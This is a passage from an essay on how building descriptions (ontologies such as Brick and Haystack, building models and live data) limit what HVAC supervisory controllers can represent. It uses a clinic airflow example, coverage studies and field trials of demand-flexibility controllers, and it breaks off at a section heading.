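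The theorem applies to every good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' deterministic, discrete-time setting, even a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so always "believes" that the door is in one of its safe states. They call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective's, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also disagree with Conant and Ashby's advice that the design of a regulator should always begin with a model.

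On this account every regulator has a model, but to say that the doorstop has one is only to say that it works. An engineer deciding what a controller has to represent needs to know which differences between situations the controller must respond to.

### States that look alike

Let s be the full state of the world, including everything the constraint depends on. Let φ(s) be the agent's representation of that state, meaning everything its choice can depend on, such as sensor readings, database labels and its memory. Let A(s) be the set of actions the constraint permits in state s.

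The agent chooses the same way in any two states with the same φ. To keep the constraint in every state, its action in s must therefore be permitted in every state s′ with φ(s′) = φ(s), which means it must lie in the intersection of the sets A(s′) over those states.

If this intersection contains at least one action for every value of φ, the agent can keep the constraint by always picking from it, even without a variable for the thing the constraint is about. If the intersection is empty for some value of φ that can occur, every way of choosing an action breaks the constraint in at least one state. Changing the objective does not help, because it only changes how the agent chooses, and more computing power does not help either. Randomizing also fails, because the constraint must permit every action the agent might take.

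A(s) should also exclude any action that is harmless now but leads to a state in which every action breaks the constraint. Virgo and colleagues handle this by requiring a collection of states that the agent and environment never leave. For each internal state of the agent, they list its look-alike environment states, leaving out those that never arise.

The thermostat needs to distinguish very little, because turning the heating on is acceptable whenever the room is below 19 °C, regardless of the weather or what the pipes are made of. The doorstop cannot distinguish between states, and does not need to, because the same action is acceptable in all of them.

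The derivation also explains why the theorems about good regulators and capable agents reach a different answer: they require the best action or one close to it, and usually only a few actions qualify. If A(s) contains only the best action, two look-alike states with different best actions share no acceptable action, so the agent must be able to tell them apart. An agent that must act nearly optimally on many tasks must therefore detect almost every difference that matters to any of them. A constraint usually permits a range of actions, so an agent can often keep it while ignoring many differences between states.

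### Three rooms with one label

Suppose a supervisory controller sets the air supply to each room in a small clinic. Its database labels every room simply "Room", as some real building vocabularies do. The controller also reads each room's temperature, but rooms of different kinds can have the same temperature. The numbers in this example are invented.

An office may receive 100 to 400 L/s of supply air. An isolation room for patients with airborne infections may receive only 100 to 250 L/s. Its exhaust fan removes slightly more than 250 L/s, so air leaks in from the corridor and germs don't leak out. Too much supply air would reverse the flow.

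Any supply from 100 to 250 L/s is safe in both rooms, so the controller can keep the constraint without any information about infections, air pressure or which room is which. But on a hot day the office needs 350 L/s to stay at 21 °C, and at 250 L/s it gets only 71% of the cooling it needs. Similarly, the satellite agent that could not tell safe drifts from unsafe ones used extra fuel.

The controller won't necessarily stay within the safe range. If its objective is comfort, it will request 350 L/s for every warm "Room" unless an engineer who knows about isolation rooms sets a limit of 250 L/s. The engineer then does the modeling, as with the fixed airflow in the meeting room. Similarly, in Baltieri and colleagues' version of the internal model principle, the "model" is a map in the designer's description of the system and need not be a mechanism inside the controller.

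Now the clinic adds a laboratory that needs at least 300 L/s to replace the air its fume hoods remove. No supply is both at most 250 and at least 300 L/s, so there is no longer a safe value for "Room":

| Rooms that look alike | Supply that is safe in all of them (L/s) |
|---|---|
| Office and isolation room | 100 to 250 |
| Office and laboratory | 300 to 400 |
| Isolation room and laboratory | None |
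| All three | None |

Even if the engineers add a large penalty for unsafe air to the objective, the controller has to send the same airflow setting to the isolation room and the laboratory whenever their readings match. At 250 L/s the laboratory gets too little air, at 300 L/s the isolation room gets too much, and at 275 L/s both are unsafe. The size of the penalties can determine which room is unsafe, but no penalty can make both safe.

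One extra feature that distinguishes the rooms would be enough, even if it isn't the room's type. For example, the controller could use the floor number if the laboratory is upstairs and the isolation room is downstairs. A controller with a memory could also tell the rooms apart by their past readings, if these differ. Alternatively, an interlock could cap the isolation room's supply at 250 L/s whatever the controller requests. Requests above 250 L/s would then be harmless there, so the interlock enlarges A(s) without changing φ.

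### When rare violations are acceptable

Engineers often accept a small chance of failure. For each value of φ, a guarantee that allows for this requires only an action that is unsafe in a small enough share of the look-alike states, weighted by how often they occur.

Suppose a larger clinic has 200 rooms labeled "Room", of which 198 are offices, one is an isolation room and one is a laboratory. On a hot afternoon the controller supplies 350 L/s to all of them. Only the isolation room is unsafe, so the violation rate is 0.5%, which meets a standard that allows 1%.

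The average doesn't show that the same room is unsafe every hot afternoon. A patient's family would probably care more about that room than about the building's average.

The rate also depends on how common each kind of room is. If the clinic turns 20 of the offices into isolation rooms during an epidemic but still labels them "Room", the same 350 L/s is unsafe in 21 of the 200 rooms, or 10.5%. A supply of 250 L/s would be unsafe only in the laboratory, but the controller's labels and temperature readings may not lead it to switch.

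## What does a building's digital description tell a controller?

The clinic's controller could not distinguish the isolation room from the laboratory because its database labeled both "Room". The contents of such a database depend on how people describe buildings to software.

Most large buildings have a building automation system, the network of sensors, actuators and controllers that runs the equipment. Each sensor reading, setpoint, command or status in the system is called a point, and the installer chooses its name. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Semantic Modeling and Interoperability* gives "air handler 1 outlet temp" as an example. Another installer might call the same reading "AHU1_SAT". Anyone who adds new software has to work out what each name refers to and connect the point to the right input, which is called point mapping.

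*A semantics-driven framework to enable demand flexibility control applications in real buildings* (De Andrade Pereira, Katsigarakis and colleagues, 2025) describes these names as bespoke and ambiguous. The names also tend to omit which room a sensor is in and which machine serves that room, so developers consult drawings, manuals and the building's operators. *HP-FLEX* (Paul, Ham and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that identifying and connecting points takes about 20% of the time needed to install model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans ahead with a model and carries out the first step of each plan. Little of this work can be reused in the next building.

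An ontology supplies shared words for kinds of things and the relations between them. The point can keep the name "AHU1_SAT", but the building's description now also records that it is a supply air temperature sensor, that it belongs to an air handler, and that this air handler feeds the meeting room. Many ontologies use the Resource Description Framework (RDF), in which every statement has three parts, such as "air handler 1, feeds, meeting room". Statements about the same thing connect to form a graph that software can search.

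### Six vocabularies

Several groups have written ontologies for buildings, and their subjects overlap:

| Ontology | Who maintains it | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Brick | A non-profit consortium of universities and companies | Equipment, points and the rooms they serve |
| Project Haystack | An open-source group with industry backing | Equipment and points, through tags such as "air" and "temp" |
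| RealEstateCore | A consortium of the same name | Buildings, floors and kinds of room |
| Digital Buildings | Google | Equipment and points across many buildings |
| SAREF | ETSI, a European standards body | Smart appliances and other connected devices |
| Standard 223P | ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers | Equipment and the ducts, pipes and wires that connect it |

Brick's developers released version 1.4.4 in May 2025 and a candidate for version 1.5.0 in June 2026 (Fierro, *Brick v1.5.0 Release Candidate 1*, 2026). The candidate adds relations for stating what each controller controls. A user who tested it counted 62,083 three-part statements in the main file.

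RealEstateCore has partly merged with Brick, which replaced its own terms for places with RealEstateCore's in version 1.4.0. In the forum thread *Brick v1.4.0 is missing some REC classes*, a user pointed out that Brick's "Team Room" now referred people to a RealEstateCore term that the release did not define. Pettersen (2026) wrote in February, in *REC/Brick update with Brick 1.4 and Connections*, that RealEstateCore's source had not been updated for two years.

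Haystack dates from 2011, and the market research firm Memoori lists Intel and Siemens among its founders. In March 2026, Qiang, Hands and colleagues still counted it among four popular building ontologies, with Digital Buildings, Brick and RealEstateCore, in *A Systematic Comparison and Evaluation of Building Ontologies for Deploying Data-Driven Analytics*. They warn that differences in meaning between the four make each harder to reuse. De Andrade Pereira and colleagues found a similar problem between Brick and another ontology, SAREF. Software written for one did not easily run in a building described with the other, so they worked out a translation. They expect SAREF to spread mainly in Europe and Brick in the United States.

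Standard 223P was meant to bring some of these efforts together. McGowan (2018), in *ASHRAE BACnet Committee Works with Other Organizations on New Standard*, reported that the committee behind BACnet, a common network protocol for building automation, would develop the standard with Project Haystack and the Brick group. The draft's second public review ran from April 24 to June 8, 2026, according to ASHRAE's *Standards Actions* (2026), and ASHRAE had apparently not published a final version by early September, more than eight years after McGowan's report.

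ASHRAE's draft *Semantic Data Model for Analytics and Automation Applications in Buildings* (2026) has terms for concentration sensors, occupancy sensors, fume hoods and coffee makers. Someone using it to describe the clinic could therefore record the fume hoods that distinguish the laboratory from the isolation room.

### Vocabulary, building model and live data

An ontology determines what people can state about any building. A building model is a machine-readable graph that uses an ontology to describe one building's rooms, equipment and points. A term for fume hoods in the ontology doesn't help the controller until someone uses it in the building model. The live data, such as a reading of 22.4 °C at 2:05 p.m., are usually in a database or on the control network, and the building model only records where to find them.

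Information can be missing at any of these levels, and each gap needs a different repair. If the ontology has no term for fume hoods, its maintainers have to add one or the building's engineers have to define their own. If the term exists but the clinic's building model omits the hoods, someone has to find out which rooms have them. If the model lists a hood's airflow sensor but the reading is stuck, the clinic needs a technician to fix it.

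HP-FLEX, the controller that Paul and colleagues developed for heat pumps in small and medium-sized commercial buildings, depends on all of these levels. Every 30 minutes it plans how long each heat pump should run, to limit energy cost, peak demand and departures from a comfortable temperature. It needs at least three points for each heat pump: the temperature at the thermostat, the cooling status and the heating status. It also gets facts from the building model that help it predict how the building warms and cools, such as the heat pump's rated capacity and the area, tilt and direction of each window.

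The comfortable temperature range and the electricity prices came from separate files because building ontologies did not yet represent them. The equipment documentation also wrongly listed some points as writable, meaning that software can change their values, so engineers had to test them on site.

HP-FLEX can work without any information about fresh air. None of its three required points measures fresh air, and nothing in its objective does either.

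### How a controller configures itself

Suppose a developer wants a supervisory controller to run in any building where every zone has exactly one air temperature sensor and exactly one air temperature setpoint. The developer first writes this requirement in a form that software can check, usually in SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language). A requirement written in SHACL is called a shape.

A program then compares the building model with the shape. BuildingMOTIF's *Model Validation*, a tutorial for a software tool from a US national laboratory, demonstrates this with three checks on a model of a small office.

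The first check is whether the model uses Brick correctly. The model passes, although it describes only an air handler, a few of its parts and two points. The second check compares the model with a manifest, a list of what this building should contain. The manifest requires one air handler, one supply fan, one damper, one cooling coil and one heating coil. The model fails because it has no heating coil. The third check is whether the model includes what a particular application needs, in this case a standard method from ASHRAE's Guideline 36 for controlling an air handler. The model fails again, and the program lists eight missing items, including sensors for outdoor and supply air temperature and the commands for heating and cooling.

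Once the model passes, the controller still has to find the points, because the check only gives a pass or a list of failures. SPARQL, a query language for RDF graphs, does this part. BuildingMOTIF's *SHACL to SPARQL Conversion* explains how the tool can turn a shape into a query automatically. For the developer's shape, the query would amount to this:

> Find every zone that has an air temperature sensor and an air temperature setpoint. For each one, list the zone, the sensor and the setpoint.

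The query also returns more specific types of whatever it searches for. A search for temperature sensors includes zone air temperature sensors, because the ontology defines them as a kind of temperature sensor. But the query omits any zone that lacks a sensor or a setpoint in the building model, even if the real room has both.

For each point in the results, the controller looks up the database entry or network address that the building model gives. It can then read the temperature, choose a new setpoint and write it for the local controller to follow.

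This makes software much easier to move between buildings. De Andrade Pereira, Pritoni and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging semantics, control specifications and assessment*, built a library of nine control applications and tested it in four simulated buildings and two real ones. More than 90% of the code could stay the same from one building to another. They add that a control program that runs in every building may not suit all of them.

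### When is a building model finished?

A building can be described in almost endless detail, and *semantic sufficiency* is a rule for when to stop. *Application-Driven Creation of Building Metadata Models with Semantic Sufficiency*, which introduced the rule, counts a model as "finished" when it contains what a given set of applications needs.

The main argument for the rule is cost. Software can generate parts of a building model from the list of points, but de Andrade Pereira and colleagues note that these lists often omit how points, rooms and equipment relate, so people still have to add much of that information by hand. Small and medium-sized buildings make up half of US commercial floor area, and each has little budget for such work. An owner gains nothing, at least at first, from paying for a description that no software uses. The rule also shows the person building the model what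 to add next, which a general instruction to be thorough would not.

De Andrade Pereira and colleagues estimate that their framework, which builds models partly from architects' digital plans, cuts the effort of developing, configuring and deploying controls by 75%.

The drawback is that the rule gives nobody a reason to describe anything that no application declares a need for. The controller in the meeting room doesn't use carbon dioxide readings, so under the rule that room's model is finished without mentioning them, even if there is a sensor on the wall. In the clinic, if the controller declares a need for only a temperature sensor and an airflow setpoint in each room, the finished model lists both the isolation room and the laboratory as "Room". Leaving out the difference between them saves money, but the controller needs that information to keep both rooms safe.

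Similarly, Paul and colleagues explain that the ontologies lack terms for comfort ranges and price signals because few other applications use them. A vocabulary that grows in response to software demand will tend to cover what existing software uses.

The rule doesn't prevent people from describing more. The U.S. Department of Energy's *ASHRAE Standard 223P* suggests that building operators could use such checks to specify the models they buy. The clinic's owner could add a line to the manifest requiring every room to have a type and a permitted range of airflow, even if no current application uses them. A later controller could then read this information without another survey of the building.

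The present controller would still not use new facts added to the building model. Its query retrieves only temperature sensors and airflow setpoints, so those facts would never reach the controller's world model. An engineer would have to extend the query and then change the calculation to use the results.

### What a passed check proves

Passing the manifest check proves that the building model contains statements of the required form. In BuildingMOTIF's tutorial, the writers had forgotten to include the heating coil in the model. They add it with a few lines of code, and the check passes. It would also have passed if the building had no heating coil, because the program examines only the model. For the same reason, a pass doesn't show that a sensor works, that it is in the room the model assigns it to, or that the controller can write to a setpoint.

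A model can pass validation because it describes too little. The tutorial's model attaches its zone temperature sensor to the air handler and contains no zones. It would pass the developer's shape, which requires every zone to have a sensor and a setpoint, because it has no zones to check. The query would then return nothing. A manifest stating the building's number of zones would catch this mistake, but only if that number is correct.

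A check also doesn't report that something is missing unless a shape requires it. The tutorial's model has no carbon dioxide sensor, and the eight items missing under Guideline 36 don't include one, so the shape evidently doesn't require it. This may be reasonable, since the guideline's methods can maintain a minimum supply of outdoor air without measuring carbon dioxide. But a model of a stuffy building could still pass the check.

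BuildingMOTIF calls a model "semantically sufficient" if it contains enough information to run the desired applications. This is useful to know before installing software, but it covers only what the software requires, not what the people in the building need.

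## How much do building descriptions leave out?

Several groups have looked beyond a single program's requirements and measured coverage, the share of a stated list that an ontology or building model can express. Their results range from 98% for one ontology to 12.5% for another, partly because the lists differ. A list may contain the points a building already has, the questions an energy auditor asks, or the questions an operator might ask on an ordinary day. Some of the figures are also for ontologies, while others are for building models.

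### Points, concepts and uses

The 98% figure is for Brick and comes from a 2016 trial cited by Qiang and colleagues. Brick's developers described six buildings and could express, on average, 98% of the points in the buildings' automation systems. That percentage counts only points that installers had already put into those systems. It leaves out sensors that were never installed, such as a carbon dioxide sensor nobody bought, and facts that aren't points, such as what a room is for. The comparable RealEstateCore pilot, at the property company Vasakronan, covered more than 80,000 sensors and actuators in ten buildings, but there is no total from which to calculate a percentage.

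McArthur and Quinn (2021), in *A case study comparing the completeness and expressiveness of two industry recognized ontologies*, reported much lower completeness scores of 59% for Brick and 43% for Haystack. They used what Qiang and colleagues describe as a large industry dataset. Brick scored 100% for expressiveness and Haystack 96%. They don't state in the abstract what these are percentages of, so the 59% can't be compared with the earlier 98%. They preferred Brick but found it "still lacking in completeness" and recommended combining it with other ontologies.

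In *Metadata Schemas and Ontologies for Building Energy Applications*, Pritoni, Paine and colleagues (2021) found 40 published schemas, ranging from simple word lists to ontologies, and 14 of them dealt with controls and metering in commercial buildings. They then assessed how well five ontologies, including Brick, RealEstateCore and SAREF, would support practical uses of a building model: energy audits, fault detection and optimal control of heating and cooling.

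An engineer setting up model predictive control (MPC) has to know how the equipment connects, how large the windows are, which way the building faces, which zones adjoin each other and which setpoints software can override. Brick 1.1, the version Pritoni and colleagues examined, could not record a room's floor area or a building's orientation, although its developers planned to add such properties in the next release. RealEstateCore lacked terms for schedules, alarms and commands. The researchers concluded that creating and using building models with the ontologies of the time would be "difficult, labor intensive, and costly."

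Their list of what the three uses require is itself incomplete. It includes only two properties of a space, its function and its floor area, and omits the conditions that the space must stay within. Yet they describe MPC as minimizing an objective "given a set of constraints". The engineer would have to get those constraints from somewhere other than the building model. HP-FLEX's developers, for example, put the comfort range in a separate file.

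### Twenty questions about an office in Melbourne

Qiang and colleagues compared four ontologies on a three-storey office in Melbourne with 69 rooms and 18 zones. They translated an existing Brick model of the office into the other three ontologies and asked 20 questions that an energy auditor would need to answer. They also scored each ontology's design on how easy it should be to maintain, query and reuse.

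| Ontology and version | Audit questions answered (out of 20) | Design score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Brick 1.2 | 18 | 3.93 |
| RealEstateCore 3.3 | 18 | 3.91 |
| Haystack 3.9.11 | 16 | 4.25 |
| Digital Buildings 0.0.1 | 2.5 | 3.60 |

Digital Buildings earned partial credit on five of the 16 questions whose details are public and failed the other 11. Its total is 2.5, so a partial answer apparently counts as half.

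Haystack had the best design score but came third on the questions. More compact ontologies get higher design scores, and an ontology can be compact partly because it makes fewer distinctions.

These are old versions. The paper went online in March 2026, but it is the manuscript of a 2023 journal article, and Brick has since reached a release candidate for version 1.5.0. The comparison may also favor Brick slightly, because the building model was originally in Brick, and anything without an exact equivalent in another ontology went into the nearest broader class.

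One of the questions is what each room is used for. Brick and RealEstateCore have separate classes for room types such as offices, conference rooms and restrooms. In the versions tested, Haystack and Digital Buildings had a single general class, so software that asked about the Melbourne office would get "room" 69 times. A controller in the clinic would get the same answer for the isolation room and the laboratory.

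Another question is whether each room is occupied. Digital Buildings has terms for rooms and for being occupied, but Qiang and colleagues found no suitable relation to connect them. A person using it could not state that the meeting room has people in it.

All four ontologies represent geometry poorly, including the sizes and shapes of rooms and which rooms are next to each other. This matters for the isolation room, where air must flow in from the corridor. A model that can't record which space is on the other side of the door can't fully express that constraint.

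Brick, RealEstateCore and Haystack all got full marks for a question about the operating parameters of each piece of equipment, such as setpoints and schedules. The Brick query that earned full marks lists every point attached to the equipment. The result would include the setpoint for the isolation room's air supply, but not the requirement that this setpoint never exceed 250 L/s. None of the 16 public questions is about a limit of this kind, so an ontology could be used to answer all of them even if it couldn't express such a limit.

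### A census of 37 real buildings

While the Melbourne questions tested ontologies, Jung (2026), in *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?*, measured building models and the data behind them. (Jung also tested an AI agent on some of the questions.)

The questions cover six subjects: temperature, energy, air quality, equipment, occupancy and lighting. Each question has up to three levels. For air quality, the first level is a reading, such as the carbon dioxide concentration in a zone. The second is a comparison with some reference, such as whether the concentration exceeded 1,000 ppm while people were in the zone. The third is the cause, which might be too many people or too little outdoor air. There are 76 levels across all the questions, and a building's score is the share of them that can be answered from its data.

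A separate score for control has eight levels, two each for temperature, air quality, equipment and lighting. In each pair, one level records whether the model contains a point through which software could set a target, and the other records whether it contains a point that drives the device directly.

Jung applied both scores to 37 public building models that connect at least one point to recorded data. The median model covered 12 of the 76 levels, for a score of 0.16. A simulated office with only zone temperatures and temperature setpoints gets the same score. The best real building scored 0.50. On the control score, the median was one of eight levels, or 0.125, and 13 of the models had no control points that counted toward it.

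The buildings differ less in how much they record than one might expect, because most of them record the same few things:

| What the model connects to data | Models (out of 37) |
|---|---|
| Supply air temperature | 32 |
| Equipment load, such as airflow or water flow | 25 |
| Whether equipment is running | 23 |
| Zone temperature setpoint | 17 |
| Power used by individual equipment | 11 |
| Occupancy | 1 |
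| Carbon dioxide | 1 |
| Whole-building electricity meter | 0 |

Similarly, software could control equipment in 20 of the buildings, temperature in 17, ventilation in three and lighting in none. In 16 of the 17 buildings with temperature controls, the model includes commands that drive devices such as dampers, valves or heaters. Only one of the 37 models has carbon dioxide data, so at least 15 let software change the heating, cooling or airflow in a room without data on how stale the air becomes, as with the controller in the meeting room.

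The control scores are upper bounds because, as Jung points out, no building model records whether the automation system would let outside software write to a point.

### Points without usable data

The scores above count only points that the model connects to recorded data. Jung also calculated the scores with every point in the model counted. Of 45 models, including eight with no connected data, 15 describe more than their data can support. In nine of those 15, the connected data is not enough to answer any question.

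In one published simulation, the model of a large office describes 761 points as having data, but the release contains data for 93. The data described would be enough to answer 74 of the 76 levels, but the data supplied is enough for 49.

Connected data can be unusable too. Jung examined year-long sets of readings from the eight real buildings with the most connected data, and counted a set as usable if it had a value for at least 90% of the hours and included at least three different values. Of the 2,683 sets, 2,008 (75%) were usable. For zone temperature setpoints, 622 of 700 sets were usable. None of the 181 sets for heating commands were, because the systems had recorded those commands only about once every eight hours.

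None of the 104 occupancy sensors passed either. Each sensor's reading never changed during the year, so relaxing the rule would not have helped. All 104 must belong to the one building in the census that has occupancy data, so none of the 37 buildings has occupancy data a controller could use.

A broken sensor can be worse than a missing one. If the meeting room has no occupancy sensor, an engineer may set the airflow for 40 people to be safe. If it has a sensor that always reads "empty", a controller that reduces ventilation in empty rooms will reduce it during meetings too.

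### How far to trust the census

Researchers assembled nearly all of these models for a testbed, so the census describes public research datasets rather than buildings in general. A building may also have sensors that its model omits. For example, some of the 36 buildings without carbon dioxide data may well have carbon dioxide sensors. Someone would then only need to add them to the model and connect the readings.

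The scores also depend on Jung's rules for recognizing what a point measures. Many points have vague types, such as "temperature sensor", and Jung often infers the rest from what the sensor is attached to. Without those inferences, the median falls from 0.16 to 0.09 and the ranking of the buildings changes considerably. Changing the list of questions matters less, since the median stays between 0.125 and 0.20 under four alternative lists.

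Other rules make some scores generous and others harsh. One working carbon dioxide sensor anywhere in a building counts as if every zone had one, but a building that records humidity and fine particles without carbon dioxide gets nothing for air quality. Jung wrote the questions and checked them against two collections of practitioners' queries and programs, but did not ask practitioners to rate them.

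The typical building still seems poorly described. But a figure such as 0.16 is best read as a rough sign that most of these models can be used to answer questions about temperature or equipment and little else.

### Four kinds of gap

The measurements point to four kinds of gap, and the first gets more attention from ontology developers than the census suggests it deserves.

Some building descriptions leave things out because their vocabulary has no words for them. Haystack, for example, has a single class for rooms. *Development of FDD-ON* (Chen, Fricke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Haystack's core vocabulary also has no terms for faults in heating and cooling systems, and presents an ontology that adds 469 types of fault, 468 symptoms and 447 effects. Without such terms, a model may record the command sent to a damper but have no standard way to record that the damper is stuck.

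All 37 models in Jung's census use Brick, which has classes for carbon dioxide sensors, occupancy sensors and electricity meters. Few of the models include these devices even though Brick can describe them, so either the buildings lack them or nobody added them to the models.

Software can also lose track of an entry when someone changes its label. A revision of the research models in the summer of 2026 relabeled 16 building meters as generic energy sensors and left them unattached to any building. Two energy analysis programs that could run on four of the buildings before the revision could run on none afterwards, although nothing in the buildings had changed. In the same collection, 1,084 zone setpoints have classes that Brick has since renamed, and software that uses only the old names would miss them without any warning.

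The 15 models that declare more than their data support and the 104 constant occupancy sensors are examples of missing or dead data. Fixing this kind of gap often requires no new hardware, because the automation system may already record the readings somewhere.

A building model may describe a room's temperature sensor, damper and air supply without recording that the room holds infectious patients or that its air must never flow into the corridor. If the ontology has a suitable class for the room, its purpose can be added to the model. Limits are harder to record. Brick has a category of points called parameters, so a model can probably include a limit that the automation system already stores as a point, such as a maximum airflow. But a rule about infection control may exist only in a design document or in the building operator's memory.

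This last gap has not been measured well because the researchers did not look for it. Jung's second-level questions come closest, since they compare a reading with a reference. But in the air-quality example, the question itself includes the limit of 1,000 ppm, and the building has to supply only the carbon dioxide and occupancy readings. For temperature, the usual reference is the setpoint, a target that the optimizer may itself be choosing. A building could therefore score 76 out of 76 without any record of the conditions that must never occur in its rooms.

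### Why good coverage of points can miss constraints

The larger clinic has 198 offices, one isolation room and one laboratory. If each room has a temperature sensor and an airflow setpoint, there are 400 points, and a building model that describes them all correctly has 100% coverage of points. But if the model labels every room "Room", it contains no information that would lead a controller to treat any two rooms differently. Adding the types and permitted airflows of the isolation room and the laboratory would fix this without changing the coverage of points.

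The fraction of points covered also doesn't account for sensors that don't exist. The meeting room has no carbon dioxide sensor, so leaving carbon dioxide out of the room's model doesn't lower the fraction. Installing a sensor without describing it in the model would lower the fraction, even though the controller would have the same information as before.

A third reason is that checking a constraint usually takes several facts together. To find out whether the air was acceptable while people were in a room, software needs carbon dioxide and occupancy readings for that room. To find out why it wasn't, software also needs the flow of outdoor air. If each of the three were available in 90% of rooms, independently of the others, only 73% of rooms would have all three. Jung's results show the same effect across buildings. In 145 of the 573 pairs of buildings that differ in both number of connected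 points and score, or about a quarter, the building with more points has the lower score.

Averages also give every point the same weight. In a clinic with 400 points, 98% coverage leaves out eight. Leaving out eight office thermometers would have little effect, but unusual equipment is more likely to be missing. Brick's developers built its vocabulary from an analysis of what existing applications needed, and few applications need the pressure difference across an isolation room's door.

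Counting questions instead of points removes some of these problems but keeps the equal weights. By Jung's requirements, a building with no equipment power data could answer 12 more levels if it added them, while carbon dioxide data alone would add seven. An owner choosing the next sensor to get the highest score would therefore choose equipment power in 26 of the 37 buildings, a whole-building electricity meter in ten, and carbon dioxide in only one.

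Jung's method lets an owner give more weight to air quality, and most pairs of buildings keep the same order when the weights change. But the owner has to know in advance that air quality deserves more weight. In the clinic, the most important fact may be one that isn't on anyone's list of questions, such as which way the air moves when the isolation room's door is open.

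## What happened when controllers ran real buildings with information missing?

Researchers have run supervisory controllers in occupied buildings whose descriptions had gaps like these. Most trials saved energy or money and drew few complaints from occupants. The software made the important choice in some cases and a person made it in others. The researchers did not design the trials to determine whether a problem came from missing information, a poor objective, or a faulty sensor or actuator, so any diagnosis depends on the details they happened to publish.

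### A small office in New York

Electricity prices often rise when demand is high, and a building can save money by using less power at those times. De Andrade Pereira, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling portable demand flexibility control applications in virtual and real buildings*, wrote a program that does this for heating. Before an expensive period, it raises the setpoints so the building stores some heat. During the expensive period, it lowers them and lets the rooms cool slightly. They tested the program for four days in March 2023 in a 351 m² New York office with several heat pumps, and the electricity cost fell by 27%.

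The program follows if-then rules, so it isn't an optimizer. Unlike the robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it would not find a way to exploit a neglected quantity. But it needs many of the same facts about a building as an optimizer would, and several were missing.

For each zone, the program looks for a temperature reading, a setpoint, the lowest and highest permitted setpoints, and an occupancy reading. The researchers tried it in the New York office and in four simulated buildings. None of the five had an occupancy sensor the program could use, so the researchers gave it each building's occupancy schedule instead. In their design rules, they warn that a predetermined schedule can lead to improper control actions, because the program then can't tell a full office from one that has emptied early.

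That mistake does little harm in heating. The program might preheat an empty office on a public holiday, or fail to preheat for someone who comes in on a Sunday. The same substitution would be riskier in a program that controlled ventilation.

The office's building model also had no accessible points for the lowest and highest permitted temperatures, so the researchers typed in fixed values. The program's calculation then included the limits, but only because someone knew about them and entered the numbers. If the building's operators later changed the permitted range, the typed values would stay the same until someone edited them.

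A more serious omission was that the general program had no rule about total electricity demand, which jumps if all the heat pumps preheat the office at once. The researchers added a layer that made the heat pumps take turns, with priority based on how far the temperature was from the setpoint and how long each unit had been idle.

In two of the four simulated buildings, which had no such layer, preheating raised peak demand. It did not do so in the real office, and de Andrade Pereira and colleagues credit the rotation. The buildings differ in many other ways and nobody ran the office without the added layer, so the comparison only suggests that the rotation was responsible. Still, this is probably the trial's best example of a constraint that the software would have broken if an engineer had not noticed it was missing. The software would have broken it because it had no variable for total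 demand.

At one point during the four days, somebody changed a setpoint by hand, which is called an override. The controller soon reversed the change because it keeps writing new setpoints. Nothing in its calculation represented the person's request for a different temperature.

However, the program could read the setpoint and compare it with the value it had last written. A difference would have shown that someone or something else had intervened. No sensor was faulty, and the data existed, but the model didn't use them, as with the carbon dioxide log that only the maintenance staff check. The rules could also be at fault, because they gave a person's request no weight. The published details don't support one explanation over the other.

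Apart from the override, the researchers report no complaints from the occupants. That is mildly reassuring about temperature, because people quickly notice a cold office, but it is much weaker evidence about anything else. Carbon dioxide has no smell, and the published results cover setpoints, power and cost, so air quality could have changed without anyone noticing.

### Student rooms that never reached their setpoints

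The same group tested a similar rule-based program in February 2024 in a student residence at the Technical University of Crete. The building has 20 rooms, each with its own air conditioner for heating and cooling and a thermostat that senses temperature and occupancy. One version reduced heating when electricity was expensive, and another reduced it when generating electricity caused high carbon emissions.

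Here the occupancy sensors existed, and the building model included them. The Brick vocabulary can express a room's ordinary minimum setpoint, but neither Brick nor SAREF could express the minimum temperature that applies while the building is reducing its load. De Andrade Pereira and colleagues therefore wrote that number directly into the program, along with the links to prices and emissions. Their 2026 software library still reads this minimum from a separate settings file, because popular ontologies had not added a term for it.

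The vocabulary lacked a word here, and a person filled the gap before it could do harm. If that person had forgotten, the automatic check described earlier would not have caught the gap, because in the New York project de Andrade Pereira and colleagues left out of the check any requirements that Brick can't express.

The trial in Crete did have a different problem, which was that the rooms could not reach their setpoints even before the new program took over. The program reduces heating only in rooms that are within a comfort range, so it would never have started in rooms this cold. The researchers raised the default setpoint to 26 °C, which they describe as high for winter, and lowered the bottom of the comfort range to 20 °C, which they describe as low.

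People, rather than an optimizer, relaxed the comfort constraint so that the controller could run. This was sensible in a short software test, and they say openly that they did it. A report of the trial that gave only the share of time within the comfort range would have concealed the change.

De Andrade Pereira and colleagues list several possible reasons for the cold rooms. The building may store little heat, or the air conditioners may be too weak. The program's temperature sensors may have differed in accuracy or position from the ones inside the air conditioners. Students may also have opened windows or switched their units off, which they were free to do.

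The diagnosis depends on which of these explanations is right. A weak air conditioner is an equipment limitation, and disagreement between two sensors is a measurement problem. An open window is closer to missing representation, because the program's list of required points includes nothing about windows, so it can't distinguish a cold room with an open window from any other cold room. The units were often idle for long periods, so at least some of the time the program was changing setpoints on machines that weren't running.

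The idle machines also make the savings hard to interpret. During load reduction periods, demand averaged about 35% below its estimated normal level with the price-based version and 60% below with the emissions-based version. The researchers caution that occupancy and students' own use of the air conditioners may have contributed to these reductions. They also estimated normal demand from the three highest of five days, adjusted for the weather, which may overstate the cuts.

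### The same program in two Californian buildings

In its 2026 trials, the group ran the same load-reducing program in two California buildings, a 630 m² commercial building with 13 zones and a 37 m² building with one zone. The larger building saved 28.5% of its energy cost and the smaller one 4.4%. These percentages depend on a test price signal, which the researchers shifted by two hours so that the expensive morning period would fall when people were in the buildings.

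Degree-hours measure discomfort by combining how far a zone is outside its temperature limits with how long it stays there. A room that is 2 °C too cold for three hours adds 6 degree-hours. The larger building averaged 1.5 degree-hours per zone per day, and the smaller one averaged 18.4.

The small building loses heat quickly at night and has little heating capacity, so it was cold in the morning whatever the program did. The program has a variable for comfort, which people cared about. Before reducing the heating in a zone, it checks whether the zone is already hard to keep comfortable. In the small building, this check delayed the load reduction and so reduced the savings.

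De Andrade Pereira and colleagues plausibly attribute the discomfort mainly to the building. I would put it down to limited equipment, but it is hard to say how much the program added because their comparison gives discomfort only for the days when the program was in control.

### A month of each method in an Indiana house

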